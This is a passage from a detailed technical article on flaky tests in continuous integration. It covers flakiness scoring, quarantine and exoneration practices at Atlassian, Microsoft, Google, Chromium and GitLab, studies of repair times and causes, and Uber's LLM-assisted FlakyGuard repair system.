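| Entropy | 70.5% | 61.0% | 65.3% |
| Flip rate, best weighting tested | 79.1% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Best flip rate plus test durations | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
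| Best flip rate plus two counts of code changes | 95.2% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

Apple's weighting did about as well overall as the simple rule that the project's developers already used. It raised fewer false alarms but missed 42% of the flaky cases. This is a harsh test of Apple's method, because Gruber and colleagues removed the repeated runs on the same version and treated every run as a separate epoch. It does show how much the method depends on those repeated runs, since without them a change of result could always be due to a change in the code.

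That also explains why information about the code helped so much. The best model used the flip rate, the number of changes to C++ source files in the last 54 days, and the number of files in the current change. If a test's results keep flipping while the code hardly changes, flakiness is the more likely explanation. However, the 95.5% figure comes from 200 cases in one project, and the researchers used the same cases to choose the two counts from 125 candidates, so it may be lower on other projects.

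Like Google's count of transitions, the flip rate can miss a test that rarely fails. If a test fails independently with probability p, its expected flip rate is 2p(1 − p). For the test that fails once in 500 runs, this is 0.4%, which is below the cut-off of about 1% that worked best for the unweighted flip rate in the automotive data. The expected flip rate is 18% both for a test that fails 10% of the time and for one that fails 90% of the time. Entropy has the same symmetry, which Meta removed from its own model.

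*Towards an Actionable Flakiness Score* similarly criticises scores that measure how often results change, because they give the quantity of flakiness at one moment but not its severity or which outcomes are involved. The paper proposes a separate score for each of these. Combined into one number, the new scores performed about as well as existing ones, so their benefit comes from reading them side by side, which revealed groups of tests with similar behaviour.

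### Atlassian's Flakinator

Atlassian, the maker of Jira, combines retries with a Bayesian score in a system called Flakinator. Atlassian reports that flaky tests had caused up to 21% of main-branch build failures in the repository for Jira's user interface. In the repository for Jira's server code, they caused about 15% of failures, and the reruns wasted more than 150,000 hours of developer time a year, roughly the work of 80 full-time developers. Atlassian does not explain how it counted the hours. If they include time developers spent on other work during reruns, the real loss was smaller.

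Flakinator handles more than 350 million test executions a day from over 12 Atlassian products. When a test fails, a program in the CI pipeline checks whether the system already lists it as flaky. If not, the program retries the test until it passes or reaches a limit that depends on the type of test. If a retry passes, the test is added to the list, which later builds can use. Atlassian says this method detects 81% of flaky tests in certain products, but gives no figures for the others.

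The Bayesian method gives each test a score between 0 and 1, based on a moving window of past runs, how much the test's duration varies, whether its results differ between environments, and how often it needs retries. Flakinator quarantines flaky tests, opens a Jira ticket with a deadline for the owning team, and keeps running the tests outside the normal gate. It returns a test to normal use if the test stays healthy for a set period.

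Atlassian reports that Flakinator has so far "recovered" more than 22,000 builds and identified 7,000 different flaky tests. A recovered build is presumably one that would have failed if the system had counted a flaky test's failure. The number of recovered builds supports the claim that Flakinator saved developers time by preventing interruptions. Its effect on product quality is unknown, because some of the ignored failures may have been real regressions and Atlassian doesn't report how many.

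Atlassian describes the Bayesian analysis as calculating the probability that a test is flaky, which differs from what Meta measures. After many runs, a test that fails once in 500 runs is almost certainly flaky, so Atlassian's probability would be close to 1, while the test's score under Meta's model would be 0.002. Both numbers are correct, but a company that mistook the first for a failure rate would quarantine a test that almost never causes trouble.

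Atlassian also sells a simpler form of scoring to customers of Bitbucket Pipelines, its CI service. *Understand and manage flaky tests in Bitbucket Pipelines* describes a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how often results flip, with more weight on recent flips. By default, the service marks a test as flaky if it scores above 80 and has run at least 10 times. The documentation gives no formula, so 80 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of results flip. If it did, even a test that failed at random half the time would score only about 50 and would not be marked as flaky.

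The service quarantines tests automatically only if an administrator enables the feature. This is a sensible default because ten runs is a small sample and wrongly quarantining a test does more harm than mislabeling it. A developer who disagrees with a test's status can change it by hand, and the service keeps that status for 15 days while continuing to update the score.

### Scoring a single failure

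A test's score is an average over many changes, and it can differ greatly from the chance that a particular failure is flaky. The earlier test, with pb = 0.02 and pf = 0.10, fails on its first attempt 11.8% of the time, and 83% of those failures are flaky. If a developer has just rewritten the code that the test covers, and the chance of a bad state for this change is 30%, the test's score is still 10%, but only 19% of failures would be flaky.

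Some systems therefore score each failure separately. Researchers have tried this on open-source projects. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), for example, covers the Chromium browser. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) describes a newer system, SCOUT, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues built for databases that run across several machines. Several of the researchers work at PingCAP, which makes one such database, TiDB.

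When a CI run fails, SCOUT estimates the probability that the failure is flaky, then either reruns the job or escalates the failure for debugging. It uses measurements from the two minutes before the failure, such as disk and network delays and time spent waiting for locks. It can also use facts known before the run and the test's history, including its past failure rate. SCOUT does not use error messages or logs, because it has to decide immediately and, by design, uses only information that exists by the time of the failure.

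The decision depends on the costs of different mistakes. Let p be the estimated probability that the failure is flaky. A rerun always costs c_auto, and it costs a further c_fp if the failure is persistent, because the rerun delays the diagnosis. Escalating a flaky failure costs c_fn in wasted debugging. Rerunning is cheaper on average if

c_auto + (1 − p) c_fp < p c_fn,

which means that p must exceed

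(c_auto + c_fp) / (c_fp + c_fn).

With the main costs that Zhu and colleagues use (0.15, 1 and 8), the threshold is 1.15/9, or about 13%. SCOUT should therefore rerun even a failure that is probably real, because a rerun takes much less effort than a pointless investigation.

A threshold like this works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the failures given a probability of 20% turn out to be flaky. On 736 simulated failures, calibration reduced SCOUT's total cost from 765.4 to 496.9. The uncalibrated total is a weak benchmark because it equals the cost of rerunning everything. Escalating every failure, which requires no score, would have cost 81 × 8 = 648, since the published costs imply that 81 of the failures were flaky. Calibrated SCOUT's total was about 23% lower than that.

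In the same simulation, a model that used only test history and code changes ranked failures barely better than chance, while machine measurements helped noticeably. But the simulator's faults altered both the measurements and the chance that a rerun would pass, so the measurements were bound to be informative. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately caused faults in real TiDB clusters and collected 341 failures, of which 57% were flaky. On a ranking metric where chance would score about 0.57, the machine measurements did modestly better at 0.623, while short error messages scored 0.561.

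SCOUT's training labels are also imperfect. A failure is labeled flaky if any rerun passes, so one that would have passed on the fifth rerun is labeled persistent if CI stopped after three. Zhu and colleagues replace this hard label with the estimated probability that more reruns would have produced a pass. With the values from their simulation, a test that has failed three reruns gets a label of about 8% flaky instead of 0%, because it has about an 8% chance of passing in five more attempts. In that simulation, the average gap between predicted and actual flaky rates fell from 32 percentage points to under 3.

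Zhu and colleagues report that they have deployed SCOUT in production and that it makes 95% of its decisions within 1.17 milliseconds once it has the measurements. If too many important measurements are missing, SCOUT can turn off automatic reruns and escalate the failure to a person.

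## What quarantine does to a test result and to the build report

Companies use the word "quarantine" for several ways of handling a test that a rule or a score has marked as too flaky. Some companies stop running the test. Others keep running it but ignore its failures, either always or only when there is evidence that the code change did not cause them.

The online shop's email test fails on busy machines because it waits only half a second. The table shows what usually happens when a developer submits a change and the test would fail if CI ran it once.

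| Practice | Does the test run? | Does its failure block the change? | What does the build report show? | Does its history continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | No | No | "Skipped", or nothing | No |
| Suppression | Yes | No | A failure with a flaky label, or a separate count | Yes |
| Removal from the tests chosen for a change | Not for this change | No | Nothing | Only if other runs include the test |
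| Failing only after three failures in a row | Yes, up to three times | Only if all three attempts fail | A pass, if any attempt passes | Yes, if the system stores every attempt |
| Listing failure as an accepted outcome | Yes | No | An expected result, which counts as a pass | Yes |
| Exoneration of one failure | Yes | Not this time | An exonerated failure, ideally with the reason | Yes |

Suppose the change really has stopped the shop from sending emails. Skipping, suppression, removal (Meta's penalty for tests that owners don't repair) and accepting the failure would all let the fault past this test. The three-failure rule would catch the fault because the test would fail every time. Exoneration might catch it, depending on the evidence CI requires.

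### Skipping a test

Skipping a quarantined test saves machine time but produces no result. *On disabling tests*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, lists several ways to skip tests. Developers can leave a whole test program out of the build, exclude one test when compiling for a particular platform, add a marker such as "DISABLED_" to the test's name, or list the test in a separate file.

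These methods leave different traces. A test with a marker is still in the compiled program, so a tool can count it and may be able to run it on request. If developers exclude the test at compile time, only the source code shows that it exists. A test can also skip itself, for example by exiting early with "success" when it finds no graphics processor on the machine. The report then shows a pass for a test that checked nothing. Even the project's own developers therefore have difficulty listing every disabled test.

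Chromium's developers have disagreed about whether flaky tests should keep running. The project once had "FLAKY_" and "FAILS_" markers that let developers run a test and collect its results. Chromium's *Handling a failing test* explains that developers stopped using them because of slow build machines and false failures. In Pranke (2017), *Flakes & retries*, an engineer on duty to watch the builds wrote that he thought the policy was to disable every flaky test, but the documentation suggested letting them run. A colleague supported disabling them but warned that when a long-reliable test suddenly starts to flake, a recent change is typically the cause and developers should undo it.

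Skipping also makes mistakes in the flakiness record harder to notice. Tuist's *Rolling flaky and reliability alerts no longer double-count re-inserted runs* (2026) describes such a mistake in the company's commercial testing product. The software counted some runs several times, which inflated flakiness rates, and it automatically skipped 615 reliable tests for one customer. If those tests had kept running, their passes would have been evidence that something was wrong.

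### Suppression at Microsoft

Microsoft runs every test and suppresses the failures of quarantined tests. *Improving developer productivity via flaky test management* (Thummalapenta, 2022) describes the system, which is part of two internal services, CloudBuild and CloudTest. CloudBuild builds software across many machines, and CloudTest runs the tests.

The system first finds flaky tests by applying the retry rule to CloudTest's results from the main branch. Microsoft tried more advanced algorithms, but Thummalapenta reports that simple retries work impressively well for large, established test suites. Teams can also use their own rules, and one team considers a test flaky if it passes for some users and fails for others within a set time. Such mixed results are weaker evidence of flakiness than a retry if the users are testing different code.

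The system then files a bug and assigns it to the test's owner. If no owner is listed, it goes to the developer who has changed the test frequently in recent work. The bug describes the failure, links it to the affected test sessions and explains how to find the latest failures, in case nobody looks at the bug for a while.

From then on, the test's failures don't block changes. The system processes test results after the run, so it doesn't depend on the programming language or test framework, which suits Microsoft because the company uses many of both. The system also labels the test as flaky on the pull request, the page where other developers review a change before it joins the main branch.

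A test can leave quarantine in two ways. When a developer closes the bug, the system automatically releases the test, and its next failure blocks a change again. The system also monitors the suppressed results, and it releases the test and closes the bug if the test has not been flaky for a certain period. The second way works only because Microsoft keeps running quarantined tests, since a skipped test would have no recent results to check.

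Suppose the shop used this system. On Monday, the email test fails on the main branch and passes its retry, so the system files a bug and quarantines the test. On Tuesday, a developer accidentally deletes the code that sends the email. The test now fails on every attempt, but the system still suppresses the failure because the test is quarantined, regardless of the cause. The developer sees a passing build with a flaky label on one test. The label is the only hint that something may be wrong, and a harmless timing failure would produce the same label.

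By February 2022, more than 100 product teams at Microsoft used the system. It had identified about 49,000 flaky tests and helped 160,000 test sessions pass that would otherwise have failed. Thummalapenta does not give the total number of sessions, so we don't know what share benefited.

Like Atlassian's recovered builds, the 160,000 sessions are good evidence of fewer interruptions but don't show that every suppressed failure was flaky. Thummalapenta adds that developers had closed many of the bugs, and takes this as a sign that the tests were improving. This is plausible, but the system also closes bugs automatically when a test stops flaking, so a closed bug doesn't always mean that someone repaired the test. To add pressure, some teams block pull requests from any developer with more than 10 open flaky-test bugs.

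### Google's three failures in a row

In 2016, Google used several measures that kept flaky tests in the gate. Micco reports that developers could rerun only the failed tests or have CI rerun them automatically. They could also mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row.

This rule removes most false alarms. If the email test flakes 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of three flaky failures in a row is

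0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. The rule still catches a regression that makes the test fail every time. But, as with other retry rules, an intermittent bug can get through. A change with a race condition that makes the test fail half the time would pass 87.5% of the time.

The main drawback is delay. In Micco's example, a developer's change breaks a 15-minute test. CI reports the failure only after three runs, which take 45 minutes. Someone then has to work out whether the test is broken or has flaked three times in a row.

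The wait does make the failure more informative. If 1% of changes break the email test completely and it flakes 10% of the time on the rest, the probability that the change broke the test is about 9% after one failure and 91% after three. That is probably worth half an hour of extra machine time, at least when the developer has other work to do. Micco himself objects that the rule encourages developers to ignore flakiness until their tests start failing three times in a row. A test that went from flaking 1% of the time to 20% would still pass at least one of three runs more than 99% of the time, so its owner might not notice.

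Google's automatic quarantine, which also filed a bug, could still catch such a test. Another tool looked for changes in how flaky a test was and tried to find the code change responsible. The second tool partly makes up for the bugs that quarantine can mask, because a sudden increase in flakiness may be the only visible sign of a new race condition.

### Chromium's lists of accepted outcomes

Chromium has a more selective form of quarantine for two groups of tests. One group covers graphics hardware, and the other covers Blink, the part of the browser that displays web pages. Chromium's *Expectation Files* describes text files in which each line names a test and the outcomes to accept from it:

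| Listed outcome | What CI does |
|---|---|
| Pass | Runs the test and expects it to pass, which is the default |
| Failure | Runs the test and treats a failure as a pass |
| Crash | Runs the test and treats a failure due to a crash as a pass |
| Timeout | Runs the test and treats a failure due to a timeout as a pass |
| Skip | Does not run the test |

A line can also include a bug number and apply to only one kind of machine. For example, it can allow a test to fail on Windows with a debug build of the browser, while the same test still blocks changes on a Mac. Quarantining the whole test would remove its protection on both.

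A line in Blink's test expectations may list several outcomes for a test. Chromium's *Web Test Expectations and Baselines* explains that CI then treats the test as flaky and accepts any listed outcome. If the line lists Failure and Pass, the test can produce the right or the wrong output without blocking a change, but a crash is still unexpected, so the test still protects against some bugs.

The more results the list accepts for a test, the less protection the test provides. Chromium's main file for these tests accepts Failure and Pass for a test of network connections whose result depends on the HTTP version it uses. For a test of MutationObserver, which lets a web page respond to changes in its own content, the file accepts Crash, Failure, Pass and Timeout. No result of that test can be unexpected, so it uses machine time and adds to the history but can't stop a bad change.

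The file does not normally allow Skip as the only outcome. According to Chromium's comment at the top, flaky tests should keep running so that developers can collect data about their flakiness and update the list. There are exceptions, such as tests so slow that they usually time out. The rule keeps the history that a "DISABLED_" marker would lose, but running the tests takes machine time, which is why developers dropped "FLAKY_".

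Chromium's documentation treats adding a line to the file as a poor solution. If a test's output has changed, developers should normally save the new output as the baseline, the recorded result against which CI compares later runs. They should do this even if the new output contains an error, because the test can then keep checking the rest of the page while someone fixes the bug. For a flaky test, which has no single output to save, the documentation strongly recommends undoing the change that caused the problem over adding a line and fixing the bug later.

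Lines can still stay for a long time. Chromium keeps a separate file for lines whose bugs have had no activity in three months. Only some kinds of line, such as those for a single platform, may move there. If a stale line applies to every platform, Chromium instructs developers to delete the test.

### How Chromium exonerates a failure

Accepted outcomes apply before a test runs, while exoneration applies after a test has failed on a particular change, when CI checks for evidence that the change did not cause the failure.

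One way to check whether a developer's change caused a test failure is to run the test again without the change. If it still fails, the change probably wasn't the cause. A sample record in Chromium (2020) contains the test's identifier, the configuration in which it ran and an explanation that it failed without the change, so readers can see why CI disregarded the failure.

LUCI Analysis, the service that analyses Chromium's test results, can also use a test's recent history to report whether the test was stable enough to block changes. The settings in Chromium (2022) define two criteria, which the service applies to the last 14 days of results. The first is a failure rate, which covers tests that somebody else's change has already broken, and the second is a flake rate, which covers tests whose results vary.

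Chromium's *[Analysis] Implement QueryStability RPC* describes several improvements to this check. The service now looks at a single branch, so results from a release branch don't mix with those from the main branch. It can use all 14 days of data for tests that seldom run. It also counts consecutive failures, which should let CI exonerate a completely broken test sooner.

The service also judges a test by its results near the commit being checked. Suppose someone repairs the email test in commit 1,200, but CI is checking a developer's change on top of commit 1,190. The test fails because that version lacks the repair. If the service looked only at the most recent results, the test would seem healthy and the developer would seem to be at fault. Results from around commit 1,190 show that the test was already failing there, so CI can exonerate the failure.

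A build script sends the service a list of failed tests with their configurations and commit positions. The service returns its analysis of each test and the criteria it applied. The script module in Chromium (2023) treats a response without these parts as an error, which is safer than assuming the tests were flaky.

Both kinds of evidence can lead CI to excuse a real regression. Suppose the email test flakes 20% of the time and a developer's change stops all emails. If CI runs the test once without the change, there is a 20% chance that the test flakes and CI wrongly blames flakiness for the failure. If CI relies on history and 20% is over the limit, it makes this mistake every time. Using history requires no extra run, but for a persistently flaky test it has the same effect as suppression. The explanation in Chromium's bug settings describes such tests as "unable to prevent new breakages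 from landing".

An exonerated failure remains in the test's history. Chromium's *[Analysis] Derive verdicts from test results in resultCollector* made LUCI Analysis use the individual results to determine whether an exonerated run was flaky or failed consistently, because the engineers who monitor test quality wanted to know. The same change made the service ignore skipped runs, and it saves nothing if every run of a test was skipped.

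### When Chromium files a bug

Microsoft's system files a bug for every test it identifies as flaky, while Chromium's does so only when failures cause enough trouble. Chromium uses a service called LUCI Analysis, which groups similar failures and applies policies to each group. The limits below come from the settings for the service's development version, so the version Chromium's developers use may have different limits.

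| Problem | The policy starts at | The policy ends at | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI keeps exonerating the tests | 30 exonerated critical failures in 3 days | None in 7 days | P2 |
| Builds that engineers monitor keep failing | 10 failed builds in 7 days | None in 7 days | P1 |
| Developers can't submit their changes | 10 blocked changes in 1 day | Fewer than 3 in 1 day | P0, the most urgent |

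Each policy ends at a much lower level than it starts. Otherwise, a weekend with fewer test runs could make a problem appear solved until Monday. If several policies apply to one group of failures, the bug gets the highest of their priorities, and the service treats it as fixed only when all the policies have ended.

These limits direct attention to the failures that waste the most time, but they are less suited to finding tests that have stopped protecting the code. If CI exonerates a test's failures 29 times in three days, that alone will not produce a bug, although the test may have missed 29 chances to stop a regression. The bug priorities also put wasted time first. A test that blocks ten developers in a day gets the most urgent bug, with a request to disable it, while one whose failures CI exonerates 30 times gets a P2. This is reasonable for keeping developers at work, but they would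 complain about being blocked anyway, and nobody is likely to complain about a test that silently lets changes through.

Under these settings, the first recommendation for a flaky test that breaks a monitored build is to repair it. The next option is to move it to an information-only build, where it still runs but no longer blocks anyone. Disabling the test is the least desirable option because it reduces test coverage, though some disabled tests may continue to run on separate "reviver" builds.

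An older Chromium tool had a lower threshold for filing bugs. According to Chromium's *Flake Portal*, it filed one if a test disrupted at least three different changes in 24 hours. The tool could create or update at most 30 bugs a day, so if more tests than that met the threshold, some would have had to wait. Under both systems, a flaky test may have no bug, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the test is reliable.

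### What a passing build means

Without quarantine, a passing build means that every test CI chose to run has passed. Quarantine means a build can pass even if some tests failed or didn't run, as long as no failure counted against the change.

Even for a single test, a pass may not mean that the code is correct or that the test passed on its first run. In Blink's tests, a pass means that the page matches the baseline, which may contain a known error. In other tests, a pass may come after several failures. Chromium's Flake Portal used the term "hidden flake" for a test that failed its first run and first retry, then passed a later retry. The tool recorded these tests separately because the final result didn't show the earlier failures.

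Build reports differ in how much they show about quarantined test failures. Microsoft's internal system puts a flaky label on the test, next to the change under review. If a reviewer sees the label on a failed email test and notices that the change edits the email code, they have a good reason to look at the failure.

Azure DevOps, Microsoft's commercial service for building and testing software, lets each project choose whether to suppress failures from flaky tests. Microsoft's *Manage flaky tests* explains that, by default, a project uses flaky labels only for troubleshooting. Flaky tests remain in the test summary, and their failures can still fail the build. If a project suppresses these failures, the summary leaves flaky tests out of the pass percentage, whether they passed or failed, and counts them under "Tests not reported".

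Suppose a build runs 1,000 tests, of which 20 have a flaky label. Five of those 20 fail, and all the other tests pass.

| Setting | Pass percentage | Tests not reported | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky tests in the summary (the default) | 995 / 1,000 = 99.5% | 0 | Fails |
| Flaky failures suppressed | 980 / 980 = 100% | 20 | Passes |

The 100% is correct for the 980 tests it covers, but a reader who overlooks the other 20 will probably think everything passed. The summary would be the same if a regression had caused one of the five failures, or if all 20 flaky tests had failed. A reader can still find each flaky test, with its label, in the full test results. Microsoft's internal label is more useful to a reviewer because it identifies the test without a further search.

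The default in Azure DevOps is cautious because a team has to choose to ignore flaky failures. The suppression setting could still mislead a reader, since it updates the summary only for two standard steps, one that runs tests with Microsoft's Visual Studio tools and one that publishes results from other test programs. For anything else, a team may need its own script to suppress flaky failures, so two builds in the same company can treat the same failure differently. If a developer marks a test as flaky by hand, the mark applies only to later runs. The developer therefore can't use it to turn a failed build into a passing one, though the next run of the same change could pass.

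Fuchsia's *[roll] Roll infra/recipes [testing] Support EXONERATED status in recipes* adds an "exonerated" status to the build results for Fuchsia, an operating system that Google develops, and lists the names of the exonerated tests in the summary of passing tests. This is probably the best of these designs for a busy reader, who doesn't have to open anything else to learn that CI disregarded a failure.

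None of these labels helps a person who sees only the build's final status or a program that reads only the exit code, the number a command returns when it finishes (usually 0 for success). An exit code of 0 can mean that the shop's email test passed at once, that it passed on its third attempt, that CI ignored its failure, or that CI never ran it. The code also doesn't identify the tests whose failures CI ignored or show how those failures relate to the change. A nonzero code is nearly as uninformative, because a single flaky failure outside quarantine can produce it.

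Quarantine matters most when it affects the tests that a change depends on. Tuist found that its product was quarantining new tests on the pull requests that introduced them. Early versions of a change often fail their own tests, and the product counted those failures as flakiness without considering which branch they came from. Once quarantined, the tests could no longer block the change they were written to check. Tuist now requires a test to pass at least once on the main branch before the product can quarantine it automatically.

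## Ownership, repair and release from quarantine

A quarantined test no longer blocks merges, so developers have little reason to repair it quickly. Companies therefore triage these tests by finding an owner for each one, filing a report, ranking the repair against other work and setting a deadline. The owner then repairs or deletes the test, and a repaired test returns to the merge gate.

Suppose a company quarantines 40 tests every week, and each stays in quarantine for 10 weeks on average. If both numbers hold steady, the number of tests in quarantine at any time is

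40 × 10 = 400.

This relationship, known as Little's law, applies to any stable queue. It also gives the effect of changing either number:

| Situation | Tests entering each week | Average stay | Tests in quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 weeks | 400 |
| Detection finds half as many flaky tests again | 60 | 10 weeks | 600 |
| Deadlines halve the average stay | 40 | 5 weeks | 200 |
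| A quarter of the tests that leave soon come back | 53 | 10 weeks | 533 |

Better detection alone makes the queue longer. Fewer flaky tests block developers at random, but the company then has 600 tests instead of 400 that can't stop a bad change. With no change to detection, halving the time tests spend in quarantine would bring 200 tests back into use, provided that owners repair them rather than delete them.

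### Finding an owner

GitLab, which makes software for hosting and testing code, has a published *Test Quarantine Process*. Under this process, each test has a label for the product feature it covers, and each label belongs to an engineering group, so the test still has an owner after the person who wrote it leaves. Microsoft's fallback, which assigns the bug to a developer who has often changed the test, could pick someone who has left.

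Group ownership fails when the label is missing, wrong or shared. GitLab's *Improve automated quarantine process to ensure flaky tests are handled in time* counted 101 automatic quarantine requests that had gone more than a month without an update. More than 420 tests had shared ownership, so it was unclear which team should act.

A clean-up project described in GitLab's *Phase 1* cut the number of quarantined tests without an owner from 51 to 17 by February 2026. The team also used GitLab's AI assistant to sort 409 test files with shared ownership, and assigned 335 of them to particular teams. Assigning owners suits an AI system because a wrong guess does little harm if the team that receives the test can pass it on.

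### Filing the report

Slack automated this step for its mobile apps in 2020. Developers and support staff had been spending about 28 minutes per failure checking the test's history, finding its team and writing a ticket. The new system looks up the team, opens a ticket with the failure details and disables the test through a code change that it approves automatically. Slack made 1,185 such changes and estimates that they saved 553 hours.

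An earlier version removed flaky failures from the test results, which could lead a developer to close a ticket too soon. If an attempted repair didn't work, CI filtered out the test's failure and showed a passing job, so the developer believed the repair had worked. Any system that suppresses failures needs an exception for changes meant to repair the test, or at least a separate report of the test's result.

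Reports can also close without anyone trying to fix the test. According to a November 2025 version of GitLab's *Detailed quarantine process*, automation closed test failure reports after 30 days of inactivity. GitLab marks quarantined tests in the code, so closing the report doesn't release the test, and it can stay in quarantine with no open report to remind anyone of it.

At Microsoft, where closing a bug releases the test, the same mistake instead returns the unrepaired test to the gate, where it sooner or later fails again and gets a new bug. This wastes some developers' time, but it is probably the better outcome because the mistake becomes visible.

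### Ranking the work

GitLab's *Flaky tests* describes a weekly search for the test files that block the most CI runs. A file counts as flaky if its failures are spread over at least three days and the latest was within the past three days. A burst of failures suggests that someone has broken the main branch, so the automation treats it separately.

Ranking by disruption makes more sense than ranking by the number of flaky tests. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Muşlu and colleagues, 2020) includes data on two Microsoft projects. In July 2019, flaky failures affected only 0.4% of builds in a database project with 1,453 tests on record as flaky, but 35.7% of builds in a monitoring project with 176 such tests.

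However, tests that no longer block anyone get neglected under this ranking, as they do under Chromium's bug priorities. To counter this, GitLab also scores each group on its quarantined tests, and GitLab's *Test Health* explains that older ones lower the score more. A low score doesn't trigger any action yet, so its effect depends on whether managers care about it.

### Setting a deadline

Once GitLab's automation identifies a top flaky file, the team has 24 hours to fix it before GitLab treats the problem as a production incident. A team that can't find the cause in a day can quarantine the test, which protects other developers but extends the deadline for the repair. "Fast quarantine" lasts up to 3 days, and long-term quarantine up to 3 months.

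GitLab introduced stricter enforcement after years of growth. *Flaky tests management and processes* lists more than 5,200 flaky-test reports against 260,040 tests in March 2024, or about 2%. This rate is rough because one report doesn't always correspond to one test. The main branch passed CI 89% of the time that month. In a typical month, flaky tests contributed to at least 30% of its failures.

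The newer figures count quarantine tags in the code. These rose from 219 in January 2024 to 480 in January 2025. One tag can cover several tests, so the number of quarantined tests was probably higher. In 2026, GitLab's *Introduce Test Health Index* still described the open counts of flaky, quarantined and slow tests as drifting upward.

Some of this growth came from tests that nobody dealt with, which accumulate even when they are a small share of new entries. Suppose that of the 40 tests entering the illustrative queue each week, 36 leave after an average of 6 weeks and 4 never leave. The first group accounts for a steady 36 × 6 = 216 tests in quarantine. The second adds 4 × 52 = 208 in the first year and keeps growing. An enforced limit of 13 weeks would hold the number of neglected tests at 4 × 13 = 52.

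GitLab tried to enforce such a limit with its *Flaky Test Intervention*. Teams had until 17 October 2025 to repair, delete, quarantine or reassign the tests on a list. GitLab would then quarantine the rest and permanently delete any still in quarantine after 16 January 2026.

GitLab's "automatic" deletion of quarantined tests after three months requires the owning team's approval. In the November 2025 version of the process, an engineer responsible for CI gave the approval instead. Owners are better judges of what a test protects, but a team that has ignored three months of reminders can also ignore the deletion request.

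A test's recorded quarantine age can also be wrong. In September 2026, GitLab's engineers found that their dashboard reset this age when a test's file moved to another group, so a test quarantined for 80 days would have looked newly quarantined. They had a fix under review on 11 September.

Deadlines work better when they take effect without anyone's approval. GitLab found 32 tests that developers had left in fast quarantine indefinitely, and it now empties that list every Sunday. Any test that nobody has repaired or moved to long-term quarantine can block changes again on Monday. Lam and colleagues describe a similar limit at Microsoft, whose system suppressed a test's failures for only 30 days by default. But once a quarantine expires, the failures mostly hurt developers who happen to submit a change, and the test's owner may not notice.

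### How long repairs took at Microsoft

Lam and colleagues followed flaky tests from detection to repair in six of Microsoft's proprietary projects, which were all the projects that used the company's flaky-test system and had at least one flaky test on record. The system had tracked these projects for 181 days on average and found 2,089 flaky tests. The researchers counted a test as fixed when it left the list of suppressed tests, so their total of 1,040 fixed tests includes some that developers had deleted.

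| Project | Flaky tests found | Fixed | Median days to close a flaky-test bug | Median days to close other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cloud computing | 352 | 31 | Not available | Not available |
| Engineering infrastructure | 73 | 63 | 90 | 11 |
| Database | 1,453 | 878 | 6 | 8 |
| Monitoring | 176 | 64 | 14 | 10 |
| Search | 25 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 2,089 | 1,040 | 7 | 7 |

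The overall median of 7 days suggests that developers gave flaky tests the same priority as other bugs, though the average was longer, at 18 days compared with 13. The median mostly describes the database project, which supplied 759 of the 861 flaky-test bugs. It also excludes the half of the tests that were still waiting to be fixed. In the cloud project, developers had fixed only 9% of the flaky tests, so a median based on closed bugs would exclude the other 91%.

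Only 4 of the 1,040 fixed tests needed a second fix, in each case because the first was inadequate. In one case, the test waited only a second longer than the timeout it was checking. The 0.4% rate is a minimum, because a test counted only if it had left the list twice, which excludes any that became flaky again and were still on it. The fixed tests had also been off the list for only about 86 days on average, a short time for a rare failure to reappear.

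### Causes and ineffective repairs

For 134 of the fixed tests, developers had linked the code change to the bug, so the researchers could examine those changes. The main cause, as in the shop's email test, was that the test started background work and did not wait for it properly. Lam and colleagues attribute 78% of the fixes to this cause, but they also give a count of 87 tests, which is 65% of 134. Network problems came next at 14%, followed by concurrency at 8%. A fix could have several causes, and the researchers could not categorise 26% of the fixes.

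Most fixes (71%) changed only test code, while 12% changed the product's code. In 5% of cases, developers removed the test. For waiting problems, the most common fix was to make the test wait longer.

To check whether longer waits helped, the researchers ran five tests that developers had fixed this way 100 times each at several shorter waits. One test often failed when the wait was too short. The other four never failed, even when the wait was a tenth of the developers' value or less. In three of those four cases, the developers had described the longer wait as the fix.

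The researchers conclude that these fixes were probably educated guesses. That seems right for frequent failures, but the longer waits may have prevented failures too rare to show up in 100 runs.

Developers guess at fixes because they can seldom reproduce the failures. When the researchers ran 637 known-flaky tests 500 times each, only 119 (19%) both passed and failed. Developers told the researchers that they often tried one change after another and relied on later CI runs to show whether each had worked, so a closed bug is weak evidence that the test was fixed.

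*Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) covers 559 reports of fixed flaky tests in SAP HANA. The reports involve 587 tests and span 34 months between 2023 and 2025. Three large language models each labelled the cause of flakiness in every report five times, and a model's label counted only if it was the same at least four times. The researchers then took a majority vote across the models and settled some disagreements themselves. The labels agreed fairly well with human ones (0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

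Concurrency was the most common cause, at 23% of the reports, followed by timeouts at 16%. Brittle expectations caused another 10%, such as when a test expects rows in a certain order but its query doesn't specify one. Database defects caused 6%. Concurrency caused 39% of the reports for unit tests but only 19% for system tests.

The percentages from Microsoft and SAP are hard to compare. Berndt and colleagues gave each report a single cause and counted concurrency, timeouts and poor waiting as separate causes, although they can overlap in the same test. Both studies also cover only fixed tests, so causes that are hard to repair are probably underrepresented.

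The SAP HANA results show the value of looking for a shared cause before assigning each test to its owner. Developers used to set a separate time limit for each system test, close to its average running time, so a slightly slow run could fail. SAP switched to a global limit in early 2024, and timeout reports fell sharply. If each report had gone to a different owner, each might have raised their own test's limit without noticing the common problem.

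### Automated repair at Uber

Uber uses an LLM-based system to try to repair some of the flaky tests in its queue. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, also called FlakyGuard, which receives flaky tests from the Go monorepo through the company's ticketing system. FlakyGuard first runs a test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, or runs the whole test target if the test doesn't fail alone. It then asks the LLM for a change to the test code and runs the changed test the same number of times. If every run passes, it sends the change to developers, who decide whether to accept it.

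| Stage, over six months | Tests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| FlakyGuard attempted a repair | 1,115 | |
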